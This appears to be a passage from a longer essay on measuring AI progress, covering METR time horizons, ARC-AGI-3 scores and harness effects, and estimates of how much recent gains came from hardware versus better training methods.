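The research organisation METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. It times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put this length at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. A later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In May 2026 METR reported at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and said its tasks were too short to measure anything longer reliably.

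These figures don't mean that a model can replace a person for 16 hours, because most jobs require success more than half the time, and METR's tasks have clear goals and easily scored results. But a rise from minutes to many hours in three years is too large to be an artifact of the method.

A second test, ARC-AGI-3, measures the ability to learn something unfamiliar. It is a set of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 per cent in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent on 3 September.

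On the same day, Astra also scored 99.9 per cent. The difference came from the harness, the software that shows a model the game, passes on its moves and manages what it can remember. ARC Prize uses the lower score, from its standard harness, to compare Astra with other models. The higher score came from a harness with memory-management features that OpenAI had designed. Nobody retrained the model or built a faster chip between the two tests. The second harness may have used a different amount of computing, so the comparison isn't exact, but it is an example of how much ordinary programming can add to a finished model.

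OpenAI says Astra "saturates" the test. Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that ARC Prize says it is not claiming Astra is artificial general intelligence, and that the psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, disputes that it is. Part of the dispute is about definitions. Carlsmith's standard covers every cognitive task, so a single important failure disqualifies a machine. Someone who looks at the average over many tasks might say that machines have already passed us.

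Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The study covered only two cases, and several models have since overtaken Opus 4.8, so it shows little about the newest systems. It suggests that research judgement lagged behind programming skill in mid-2026.

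Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape that computing power is slowly flooding, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and social interaction, locomotion and hand–eye coordination on the peaks. In 1998 he expected the water to cover the peaks within another half century. Machines mastered chess first, as he predicted, but they now converse fluently while their hand–eye coordination still lags, although he had put the two abilities at the same height. More computing power brought the fastest progress where there was a huge supply of examples, and the internet contains far more conversation than recordings of what a hand feels as it handles a jar.

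### How much of the gain came from hardware

Researchers usually divide progress in AI into gains from more computing power for training and gains from better methods, which need less computing power for the same result. In 2024, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, a year of better methods has the same effect as nearly tripling the computing power.

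In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tried to extend such comparisons to newer models. Most tests become too easy within a few years, so old and new models have often not taken the same test. The researchers gave each model an ability level and each test a difficulty level, and assumed that a model's score depends on the difference between the two. This lets them place models that took different tests on one scale, as long as enough other models took both tests. Their estimate of how fast methods improve was higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them.

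Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gave a much higher estimate the same month in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level of ability, he looked at how quickly the minimum training compute needed to reach it fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall was 16-fold per year, and an average weighted by his own judgement gave 60-fold. He described the analysis as quick and possibly mistaken.

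Since the two parts multiply, we can compare them by their logarithms. Epoch AI found that the training compute of leading models grew four- to fivefold per year. If training compute grows 4.5-fold in a year and methods improve threefold, the combined effect equals that of 13.5 times as much compute. The last column shows how much of the total came from faster chips, based on Epoch AI's doubling time of 2.3 years for chip speed. The rest of the growth in training compute came mainly from buying more chips, running them for longer and using less precise numbers.

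| Yearly gain from better methods | Share of progress from methods | Share from training compute | Part of that from faster chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 42% | 58% | 12% |
| 16-fold | 65% | 35% | 7% |
| 60-fold | 73% | 27% | 5% |

These shares are rough, and counting the move to lower precision as a gain in speed would raise the last column. Even then, faster chips would account for only a modest part of recent progress, because most of the growth in computing came from spending more money.

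The bottom two rows probably exaggerate the role of methods. Scher measured how little computing developers needed to catch up with a level others had already reached. A small model can often catch up by training on a large model's answers, in which case part of its apparent efficiency comes from the computing that went into the large model.

GPT-5 was better on most tests than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, even though it probably used less training compute. OpenAI doesn't publish the figure, but Epoch AI reached this conclusion in *Why GPT-5 Used Less Training Compute Than GPT-4.5* (2025). According to Epoch AI, OpenAI started from a smaller model and put more effort into the later stage of training, in which a model practises reasoning on problems. Not every improvement therefore requires more training compute. But GPT-5 also reasons at length before it answers, so it makes up for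 some of the difference by using more compute on each question.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

The division into hardware and methods assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of computing at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Earlier work implied that better methods had made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period, and could account for a factor of less than ten. Other innovations, for which they relied on other papers, added less than another factor of ten.

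Most of the missing gain came from transformers replacing LSTMs, the networks behind most language models before 2017. An LSTM reads a text one word at a time. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computing. By extrapolating their results to the size of recent models, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers. The figure depends on that extrapolation, since nobody is likely to spend the money to train an LSTM on the scale of GPT-4.

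If they are right, there is no single answer to what share of the progress came from hardware. Suppose a new method is worth a factor of 10 on a small computer and a factor of 100 on one that is 10,000 times faster. Together, the method and the faster computer are worth a factor of a million, and there are two correct ways to divide the credit. If the method came first, it contributed a factor of 10 and the computer the remaining 100,000. If the computer came first, it contributed 10,000 and the method 100. The old and new SAT solvers fit this pattern.

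Cheap computing also helped researchers find the methods, as Moravec predicted in his indirect claim. In *Most of OpenAI's 2024 Compute Went to Experiments* (2025), Epoch AI estimated that only a minority of OpenAI's spending on computing for research went into the final training of the models it released. Much of the rest paid for trying out ideas. If one of those ideas makes the next model more efficient, the gain is usually credited to better methods, although OpenAI might not have found the idea on slower machines.

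Better methods also contributed to the growth in computing power. Companies bought hundreds of thousands of chips because transformers had proved able to use them. If the LSTM had remained the best design available, a much larger computer would have been a worse investment. Controlled experiments like those of Gundlach and colleagues can separate the effects of hardware and methods at small scale, but for the largest models there is only the historical record, in which both improved together.
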